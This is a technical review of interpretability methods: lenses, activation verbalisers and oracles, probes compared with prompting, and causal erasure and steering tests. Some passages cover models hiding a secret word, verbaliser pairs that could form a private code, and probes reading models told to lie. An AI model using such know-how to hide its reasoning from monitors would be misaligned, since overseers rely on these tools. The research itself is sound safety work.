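Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix a general tendency to say a word with whatever that prompt requires, so the Jacobians are averaged to isolate the general tendency. The top words are therefore those that a hidden state tends to make the model say, now or later in the text. An older method, the tuned lens, also uses one linear map per layer but trains it to match the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens often skips to the final answer and misses the steps in between.

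In one demonstration, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the top words changed from "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. The model wrote only the sentence it was copying. Without the instruction to think about something, the target words almost never appeared. This comparison matters because a search of a whole vocabulary across dozens of layers will find some suggestive words by chance.

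A word missing from the lens's readouts is weak evidence that the information is absent. The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they switch to the next word of output. The lens names only concepts with a single-token name, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. At each layer, a small set of lens vectors could reproduce no more than 10% of the variance in the hidden states.

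The readout is also an unordered list, so it doesn't show how concepts are related. If "Paris" appeared in the readout at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", that would show that the concept is active, but not that the model represents the tower as being in Paris. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) counts words such as "false" and "incorrect" in the readout to see whether a model registers a statement as untrue.

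### Asking a model to describe a hidden state

A third group of methods has a language model describe hidden states in sentences. The tester still reads activations, as with a probe, but must also write a prompt, so these methods have the problems of both probing and prompting.

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, can do this without training. The tester runs the model on a text, copies the hidden state of one token, and inserts it into a second run on a different prompt, such as "The name of the city is". The model in the second run, called the verbaliser, then continues the prompt using the inserted vector. If the verbaliser differs from the model under study, the tester must first fit a map between their hidden states.

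*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows how lenient the usual scoring is. Researchers insert the vector at every layer in turn and count a success if any of the outputs contains the right answer. On a test of national currencies, Llama-3.1-8B scored 31% this way, averaged over 15 source layers, but only 9% with one source layer and one insertion layer.

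Activation oracles add training. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give a copy of the model a prompt with placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this statement true?" At each placeholder they add a vector $v$ from the model under study, rescaled to the length of the hidden state $h$ already there:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

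They trained the copy on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the model's instructions, such as what tone to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the copy to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones that produced the vectors.

To check whether an oracle can report facts that are not in the text, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the tastes and origins of 100 invented people. They then gave the models only "My name is" and a name, and asked the oracle about details such as the person's favourite food. For the open models, accuracy was about 5% with untrained Patchscopes and 14% with the full oracle. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle reached 35%. Prompting worked far better on the open models, which answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly. The facts may have been poorly stored, because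 these models scored near chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions.

Oracles are more useful when prompting the model doesn't reveal the answer. Karvonen and colleagues also tested models trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals, but it often answered even when its confidence was low.

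### Telling a description from an invention

A verbaliser is itself a language model, so if it can decode "Eiffel Tower" from a hidden state, it can answer "Paris" from its own training, even if the other model hasn't stored that fact. Li and colleagues tested this by giving the verbaliser the original text instead of hidden states. On six kinds of facts, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64% this way, the same as a verbaliser trained to answer questions about hidden states, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. A good score on these tests is therefore not evidence that the description contains anything beyond the input.

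They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the hidden states, then asked the questions about the reconstruction. This method scored 82% on currencies, compared with 79% for the trained verbaliser, and 58% on athletes' positions, compared with 66%, so reconstruction doesn't fully explain the verbaliser's results. In a further test, the verbaliser and the model whose hidden states it read had different knowledge, and the verbaliser often answered from its own knowledge.

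Editing a model creates a mismatch between its stored facts and those of a verbaliser built from the unedited version. Suppose the edit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and a tester feeds the edited model's hidden states for "Eiffel Tower" to the verbaliser. If the description names Rome, the answer probably didn't come from the verbaliser's own memory. If it names Paris, the edit may have failed, or the verbaliser may have answered from its own memory.

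Natural language autoencoders replace the labelled questions with a test of reconstruction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a verbaliser $V$ writes a description $z$ of a hidden state, and a second model, the reconstructor $R$, tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Training reduces the error

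$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(h)}\big[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning that rewards lower reconstruction error. Both start as copies of the model under study and first train on text summaries written by another model. Without this step, some runs produced increasingly garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average hidden state and 1 for perfect reconstruction. It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

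That objective doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code in which the wording carries information beyond its ordinary meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information it relies on is in the ordinary meaning.

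Invented details are a bigger problem. The verbaliser made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, and this rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. After a passage about Korean historical records, for example, a description named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't include. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some signs that a claim is more likely to be true:

- It concerns the general theme of the text, not a name or a quotation.
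- It recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.
- Deleting it makes the reconstruction worse, although this signal is too noisy to settle individual claims.

These signs come from claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. Claims about what the model is thinking can't be checked this way, so they need outside evidence. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. The researchers then found training examples with prompts translated into English and replies left in the original language. This makes the descriptions credible in this case, but such evidence is rare and slow to find. The method also takes a lot of compute, since each hidden state takes about 500 tokens to describe.

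Oracles that answer specific questions are harder to check, because the question suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings shifted the oracles' scores by as much as 10%. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an unrelated explanation about a memorable brand name. If a description mentions Paris when no one asked about cities, that is better evidence than "Paris" given as the answer to "Where is the tower?"

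## When the prompt and the probe disagree

Suppose a prompted model puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, while a probe trained on other landmarks classifies "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as true. To answer the prompt, the model has to produce a city, whereas the probe only has to classify a statement that the tester has written. Only the probe has learned from labelled examples. The disagreement therefore doesn't by itself show that the model knows the right answer but doesn't give it.

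*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared prompting with probing on three sets of two-answer questions, using the older models GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The probes were more accurate in every comparison, by margins ranging from less than 1 point to more than 20. But on two of the three sets, the probe and the model rarely gave confident, opposite answers. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that answers given a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on labelled questions, its answers were more accurate than the probe's by 4.0 and 6.9 points on two sets and less accurate by 1.7 points on the third.

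### Ranking the possible answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put the two methods on one scale by having each rank the same list of answers. For a question $q$, let $A$ be the set of correct answers, such as "Paris" and "Paris, France", and $B$ the set of plausible wrong ones. A scoring method $S$ gives each answer a number. The model's knowledge, relative to that method, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

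$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}\mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\big]$$

Each term in the sum is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure. The score for the fact is the average of $K_q$ over different wordings of the question. Apart from ties, $K_q$ is an AUC computed within a single question.

The table shows an invented example for "In which city is the Eiffel Tower?"

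| Candidate answer | Correct? | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | No | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Paris | Yes | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Lyon | No | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Paris, France | Yes | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Milan | No | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Two correct and three wrong answers make six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. By output probability, "Paris" ranks above "Lyon" and "Milan", and "Paris, France" ranks above only "Milan", so $K$ is 3/6, or 0.5. The probe ranks both correct answers above all three wrong ones, so its $K$ is 1.

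Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if it can also use hidden states. They say a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average $K$ than every external score, by more than chance would explain. This definition is demanding because it covers every possible external score, and a study can test only a few.

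### Answers the model never produced

The researchers tested the instruction-trained versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions. The questions asked who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. These relations have too many possible answers for lucky guesses to matter much. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model, and another language model marked each one right or wrong. For 64% of the questions, the samples didn't include the correct answer from the database, so the researchers added it by hand.

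They used three external scores. The first was the probability of generating the answer, and the second was that probability corrected for length. For the third, called P(True), they showed the model a question with a proposed answer and asked it to choose "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden states for the question and answer together.

The probe had a higher average $K$ than the best external score for every model and every relation. The average relative gap was 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. A 40% gap could mean a $K$ of 0.70 for the probe and 0.50 for the best external score. P(True) was always the best external score, and it did especially well on Llama. Asking a model to check an answer therefore reveals some of the knowledge that seems hidden when it has to produce one.

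On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the database's answer above every wrong one even though the model did not give that answer in any of the 1,000 samples. Under stricter conditions, including a generation probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2%.

One example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but a BMW engine has the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and never produced "Volvo Buses". Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The correct answer ranked higher in three pairs by generation probability, five by P(True) and all eight by the probe.

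The practical benefit was smaller than these figures suggest. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer by hand where the samples lacked it raised accuracy to 32.0%, but that requires already knowing the answer.

### A model that always answers YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that most such gaps have a simpler cause. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, sets of premises and asked whether a proposed conclusion followed from them. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others had one change that made it invalid, such as a negation or a swapped name. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

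Villuri and colleagues then looked at the answer margin, the difference between the model's scores for YES and NO. The margin was positive for every item, so the model always answered YES, but it was usually larger for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.887. A linear probe reached an AUC of 0.964 on logical structures that were not in its training data. Comparing the two AUCs shows that most of the information about validity had reached the output.

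Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 6 and 5, and two invalid ones have margins of 4 and 3. The valid conclusions rank above the invalid ones, but the model answers YES to all four because it switches to NO only below zero. If the tester moves the threshold to 4.5, all four answers are right.

For Qwen3-0.6B, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold of about 2.9 on 29 of the 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked just as well, but this requires knowing that half of the conclusions are valid.

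Four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect, raising accuracy to between 81% and 82%, depending on how the answers were scored. They moved the average margin to almost exactly zero, while the margin's AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. They also changed the order of the items somewhat (the rank correlation between the margins before and after was 0.79), but they seem to have helped mainly by correcting the model's tendency to answer YES.

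The gap between the margin and the probe nearly vanished in larger models of the same family. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the margin's AUC was 0.980 and the probe's was 0.989. But 113 of that model's 1,200 free-form answers contained neither YES nor NO.

### Finding out what went wrong

Villuri and colleagues turn the comparison into a test of why a model's yes-or-no answers carry little or no information. The three possible diagnoses are a wrong threshold, information that is in the hidden states but not in the output, and information that is absent from both. The test requires labelled items, half of them true, and access to the model's output probabilities and hidden states.

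1. **Compute the AUC of the answer margin.** If it is high, the threshold is wrong. The tester can fit a new one on separate items or add worked examples to the prompt, and neither remedy needs the hidden states.
2. **If the margin's AUC is near 0.5, train a probe and test it on new kinds of items.** If the probe does well, the output misses information that the hidden states contain. A new threshold can't help, so the tester has to read the answer from the probe or change the hidden states.
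3. **If the probe also does badly, treat the information as absent.** There is nothing for a linear probe to recover, so the remedy is to supply the information in the prompt or train the model on it.

A model can have more than one of these problems. Qwen3-0.6B's main problem was a wrong threshold, but the probe's AUC was 0.076 higher than that of the model's output, so the output also lacked some information that the probe detected.

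A model that almost never answers Yes may also rank texts poorly. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model judging texts written from source data almost never answered Yes. Its AUC on one kind of text was only 0.421, so no threshold would have made it accurate. Linear probes on the hidden states of four such models scored between 0.861 and 0.880 on the same kind of text. The hidden states seem to contain information that the output doesn't reflect, though that information concerns the contents of a supplied text, not a stored fact.

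*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that probes trained to predict the correct option were more accurate than the models' own choices. Other probes, trained to predict which option the model would choose, were often right more than 90% of the time. The hidden states therefore contained both the correct answer and the model's wrong choice. The paper proposes realigning the two signals while the model runs.

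To check that the test can also show that information is absent, Villuri and colleagues had Qwen3-0.6B follow an ant's moves on a grid and judge a statement about its final position. With four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so the probe recovered very little. With two or three moves, the AUCs were 0.587 and 0.704. "Absent" means only that a linear probe didn't find the information. A more complex probe might find it, but would be more likely to learn the task itself.

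One reported failure fits none of the three diagnoses. When YES and NO were replaced with arbitrary letters, the margin of a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUC as low as 0.03, which means the ranking was almost perfectly reversed. Moving the threshold can't fix this, so the tester should go back to meaningful labels.

### Why an offset cannot explain the 2025 gap

Villuri and colleagues' headline finding is that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. That is well supported for their logic task, but their threshold explanation doesn't reach the study by Gekhman and colleagues, because $K$ doesn't depend on a threshold. If a model's scores for all the answers are too high by the same amount $c$, then

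$$S(q,a) + c > S(q,b) + c \quad\text{exactly when}\quad S(q,a) > S(q,b)$$

The offset can even differ from question to question, because $K$ only compares answers to the same question.

Gekhman and colleagues had also already used the answer margin, in a different form. They calculated P(True) from the model's raw scores for "A" and "B" alone, which gives

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = z_A - z_B$$

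where $z_A$ and $z_B$ are those scores. A larger margin $m$ always gives a larger P(True), so the two rank the answers in the same order. The 40% gap is what remained after this comparison. By the three diagnoses above, it would be information that the output misses, unless the probe's advantage has some other source.

The output scores could also be at fault if the model tends to score famous names higher than obscure ones, whatever the question. This bias would change the order of the answers to a single question, so it would lower $K$, and no single threshold could correct it. A tester could estimate the bias by asking the model about the same names in unrelated questions, then subtract it. None of the three external scores in the 2025 study includes such a correction.

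Ties are a smaller concern. In the Volvo example, P(True) was 0.980 for both "Volvo Buses" and the wrong answer "BMW Group". Counting that tie as half a success would raise $K$ from 0.625 to about 0.69. A model that accepts nearly everything could produce many scores so close to 1 that rounding makes them equal. An offset could lower $K$ this way, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of 40%.

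The comparison also favours the probe, as Liu and colleagues' results suggest, because the probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions while the model received an instruction and no examples. Each question appeared in only one wording, and the researchers did not optimise their instructions. Worked examples or better wording might improve the ranking by P(True), although the examples in Villuri and colleagues' experiment mostly moved the threshold. The 2025 study therefore shows that a trained probe beats three reasonable external scores, which is weaker evidence than the study's definition of hidden knowledge requires.

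### Clues in the wording of the answer

A probe may also succeed because correct answers look different from wrong ones. Villuri and colleagues found such differences when they had models write the logical conclusions themselves. For the 4-billion-parameter model, under the stricter of two marking schemes, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947. A probe on the hidden states reached 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, so a reader could spot many of the errors without checking the logic.

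Benchmarks with ready-made answers have similar problems. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reached an AUC of 0.715 on TruthfulQA, a popular set of questions about common misconceptions, using six features of the answer's wording, including its length and its use of hedges and negations. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reached 0.98 on another benchmark using a simple measure of text similarity, without access to a model.

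These cues are unlikely to explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, whose models mostly answered with a bare name. But the way they trained their probe may have introduced subtler ones. They used the model's most likely answer as a correct example only if it matched the wording in the database. They got wrong examples by sampling at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. The probe could therefore have learned to score names higher if they look like database entries, or lower if they look like unusual samples.

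In the test, the correct answer added by hand was also a database entry. If the probe tended to score such entries higher, that would raise its $K$ and most directly inflate the 9% figure. This is only a possibility, but Gekhman and colleagues report no baseline that uses the answer text alone.

Two controls would help settle this. The tester could train a simple text classifier on the same examples and compute $K$ from its scores. They could also pair the same candidate answers with a different question. If the probe still ranks "Volvo Buses" above "BMW" when the question is about a BMW car, its ranking doesn't reflect knowledge of who made the product.

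Cues in the question are less of a concern. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes how a probe can use the topic or type of question to predict whether a model will be right, without detecting anything about what the model knows. But such a cue is the same for every answer to a given question, so it can't by itself rank those answers correctly. This is an advantage of $K$ over an AUC that pools different questions.

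Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, tested whether a probe's classification of an answer depends on the question. They blocked attention from the key words of the question in 12 models and checked whether the probe's output changed. It changed for some answers but stayed the same for others, even after they removed the whole question. Classifications that didn't depend on the question were more common for obscure subjects and for questions that the models tended to get wrong.

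That finding matters here because Gekhman and colleagues' questions were hard, with an average accuracy of only 21.2%, and their probe may often have scored the answer without using the question. But the hidden states for a name also contain information that isn't in its text, such as how familiar the name is to the model, so a text-only baseline might not match the probe's success.

There is also evidence that probes can find more than surface cues. On a benchmark where models answered freely, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's text measure was at chance, while the better probes averaged 0.879 across 12 models. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a classifier given the words and lengths of the question and answer reached only 0.585 when predicting whether a model's second answer was correct. The paper concludes that surface features could not account for its probe results.

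Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that all 22 methods performed near chance on RAGTruth, a benchmark of texts written from supplied sources, but the linear probes in *Grounding Probes* scored between 0.879 and 0.894 on it. This gap suggests that the choice of model, test items and training data can matter as much as the type of probe.

### From logic items to open questions

The logic task and the factual questions test different abilities. In the logic task, the premises contain everything the model needs, the tester supplies the conclusion, and there are only two possible answers. To answer a question such as "Who wrote this book?", the model has to retrieve a name from its weights and rank it above thousands of others. The answer it writes depends on that ranking, so there is no threshold to correct.

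In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found a related difference between mathematics and facts. They trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's hidden states or another model's. On the full test sets, the other model's hidden states usually worked about as well, but the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. On questions where only one model was right, a model's own hidden states were better by about 5% for facts and no better for mathematics. This suggests that hidden states contain some information about what that particular model has stored, but it doesn't show that they contain the correct answer.

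Studies that use only prompts also find facts that models have stored but often fail to produce. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it when given the preceding text from the original article, and as known only if the model usually answered each of four questions about it correctly. Two of the questions asked for the subject instead of the object.

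By these standards, the strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% without reasoning first. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems available only from hidden states. If so, the 2025 gap partly reflects the choice of prompts.

Letting a model reason before it answers is one such remedy. Calderon and colleagues found that this recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning on four relations chosen by the same criteria as in the 2025 study. With reasoning, models gave correct answers that had not appeared in 100 samples without it.

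Part of the benefit came from the extra computation alone. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length raised accuracy on these questions from 45.7% to 55.4%. Recalling related facts helped further, but when the model invented some of those facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

Neither study measured hidden states, so it is unknown whether reasoning recovers the same answers that the probe ranked first in 2025. Researchers could test this directly by letting those three models reason about the questions in the 9% group and counting how many of the missing answers appear.

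## Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

Even if a probe ranks "Volvo Buses" above every wrong answer, the model may never use the information that the probe reads. Later layers may respond to only some of the patterns in a hidden state. Other patterns may be left over from earlier processing, or may only correlate with the fact.

Researchers test whether the model relies on a feature by changing the hidden state during a run and observing the output. They can erase the feature, swap in a hidden state from another input, or add the probe's direction to the hidden state.

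### Erasing, swapping and adding

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of how models settle on a language to write in, gives simple formulas for erasing and adding. Let $d$ be a direction of length 1 and $\mu$ the average hidden state. Then

$$h'_{\text{erase}} = h - \big((h-\mu)^\top d\big)\,d, \qquad h'_{\text{add}} = h + \alpha\, d$$

Erasing gives every hidden state the same value along $d$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Adding, usually called steering, pushes the state along $d$ with strength $\alpha$. Swapping replaces $h$ with the hidden state from another run, so it needs no direction. Causal tracing, a method for locating stored facts, also uses such replacements.

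| Test | Change to the hidden state at "Tower" | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Erase | Remove the direction that separates landmarks in Paris from others | Remove equally many random directions; supply the erased information again and see whether performance recovers |
| Swap | Insert the hidden state at "Colosseum" from another prompt | Insert a state from another sentence about the Eiffel Tower, from a random position, or with noise of equal size |
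| Add | Add a vector that points from Paris towards Rome | Add a random vector of equal length; reverse the sign |

The random controls are necessary because any large enough change can spoil an answer. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to $d$, so adding one of the same length shows what a change of that size does by itself. The tester should also check that the model still writes fluently and that its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

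A positive result supports a different conclusion in each test. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applies all three to a direction for correctness. It points out that steering shows that a direction can affect the output, while erasure shows that the model depends on it. Neither shows how many directions the model uses. Erasing one direction can hide a two-valued property from linear probes even if the model spreads that property over eight. A more selective swap, which exchanged only part of the hidden state between correct and incorrect examples, showed that the effect fitted into five dimensions or fewer.

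### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this form of the erasure test in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) to find out whether BERT uses grammatical information to predict words. For each grammatical property, they trained a linear classifier to predict it from BERT's hidden states, removed the directions the classifier used, and trained another on what remained. They repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common class, then had BERT predict words from the altered hidden states.

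In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to output, so it was right about 94% of the time before any erasure.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common class) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
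| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could predict phrase boundaries accurately, but erasing this information did not harm BERT's word predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage that erasure caused. But these erasures were at BERT's last layer, and the model may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words that BERT had to predict, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, and erasing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%.

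The result for grammatical role is harder to interpret because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions leaves the model with very little information of any kind, and random removal did nearly as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test for the first three properties in the table. This time, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for both grammatical role and fine part of speech, so by the test's own standard it gave no evidence that BERT used either property.

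They then tried mean projection, which removes only one direction per class. Each direction is the average hidden state for that class minus the average for all the others. For fine part of speech, the method removed 45 directions instead of hundreds. Word accuracy fell to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. For the other two properties, mean projection also reduced accuracy more than removing random directions did. BERT does seem to use this grammatical information, but the original method greatly exaggerated how much damage removing it causes.

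Erasure can also remove too little. After Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes at later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The later layers had rebuilt most of it, probably from traces that the linear classifiers missed or from other tokens.

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure both kinds of error with probes that play no part in the intervention. An intervention is complete if these probes detect the intended new value, and selective if their readings of other properties stay the same. In "the boy with the keys", for example, changing "boy" from singular to plural should leave "keys" plural. Every method they tried on BERT traded some completeness for selectivity or the reverse, and none was reliable at all layers. Methods that changed a property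 to a different value were more reliable at every layer than methods that erased it. This favours changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome over deleting it when testing a model, although the evidence comes from grammar in one old model.

### What a successful swap shows

A swap usually has a larger effect than the other interventions because it replaces the entire hidden state. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested swaps on Qwen3.5-4B as it worked through puzzles in writing and named several candidate answers. Just before the model named one candidate, they replaced a middle-layer hidden state with one from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate 70.0% of the time.

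The controls show that the effect depended on which candidate the inserted state belonged to. The figure was only 8.6% with a hidden state from a random position in the same text, and 0.3% with noise of the same size. A state from another mention of the original candidate left that candidate in place 98.2% of the time.

But a hidden state just before a name has to contain whatever the model needs to write that name, so success was almost guaranteed. The final answer to the puzzle changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. Similarly, if inserting the state from "Colosseum" makes the model say "Rome", that shows the state matters, but not which part of it encodes the city, because the state may also encode the Colosseum's age and shape. To find out whether the probe's direction matters, a tester has to change the state along that direction alone.

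### Splitting a truth probe into features

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked inside a single probe direction. They used a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which read factual statements under an instruction to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. To split the probe into parts, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a weighted sum of learned directions called features:

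$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. The autoencoder had 16,384 features, but only a small share are active in any one hidden state.

The researchers ranked the features in two ways. One ranking used $|w \cdot d_i|$, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe's weights $w$. The other used the gradient of the answer margin between "True" and "False", which measures how much the margin changes for a small change in $f_i$. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, and the overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features, which is far more than chance but still a small minority.

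Next, they removed sets of features by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the hidden state and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 features that appeared in both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The model always answered "True" or "False", so the flips were not garbled output.

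The gap between 27% and 6% narrowed when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, and probe-only features flipped 8.5%. Features chosen by gradient alone did no better than those chosen by the probe's weights, at about 5% to 6%, so ranking features by gradient does not reliably identify what drives the output either.

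Despite the paper's title, erasing the probe's whole direction did affect behaviour, flipping 18.1% of answers. Erasing 16 features that the researchers chose by their contribution to the probe's score, which depends on activation as well as alignment, flipped 17.6%. The weights alone don't show which features matter, because a feature can align with the probe but rarely be active.

Removing the shared features did not make the model honest either. In one test, it changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features pushed the model towards saying "True" regardless of the facts. These results all come from one model, mostly at one layer.

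### The best separator can be a poor lever

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report a larger gap between reading and steering. They gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions, such as a system prompt asking for an answer in JSON, a data format, and a user asking for plain text. The model nearly always followed the user, but probes could predict from its hidden states which instruction it would follow.

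For steering, the researchers used four such conflicts and measured what they call genuine system compliance, the share of responses that follow the system prompt and not the user, after leaving out broken responses. The filter is important because under one setting, 27.6% of responses seemed to follow the system prompt, but 98.3% of all responses were repetition loops.

Without steering, the score was 0.132. Steering with the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of four logistic-regression probes, one per conflict, raised it to 0.530. None of the four probes worked well alone; at a steering strength where their average reached 0.395, they scored between 0.11 and 0.26. Averaging probably cancels what is specific to each conflict and keeps what the conflicts share.

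Even 0.530 slightly overstates the success, because the automatic check for present tense mostly counted past-tense verbs. It passed a response that switched to the future tense and told the user that saving money was impossible. Steering had almost no effect in two of the eight test conditions.

The direction that best separates true from false statements can be a poor one to steer along. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is higher for true statements but also rises with sentence length, while the second number depends only on sentence length. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the effect of length. Steering along that direction raises the first number and lowers the second, so half of the change has nothing to do with truth. Steering along the difference between the mean hidden states for true and false statements changes only the first number.

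Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}})$$

The matrix $\Sigma_W$ records how the numbers in the hidden state vary together within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for this variation, as the probe in the example does, and a very large $\lambda$ gives the plain difference of means. To compare directions fairly, they set the strength of each so that all of them changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

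In three models from different families, the best probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means scored 0.60 to 0.89. But the difference of means steered the models better. On questions about common misconceptions, the best probe direction shifted the margin between true and false answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths for truthfulness and for sentiment. In 59 of 60 cases, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference of means as the best probe was.

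The gap was less clear for sentiment. The best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two did 27% to 56% better. But when the texts used to find the direction matched the ones used for steering, that advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. Choosing examples that resemble the intended use may therefore matter as much as the formula for computing the direction.

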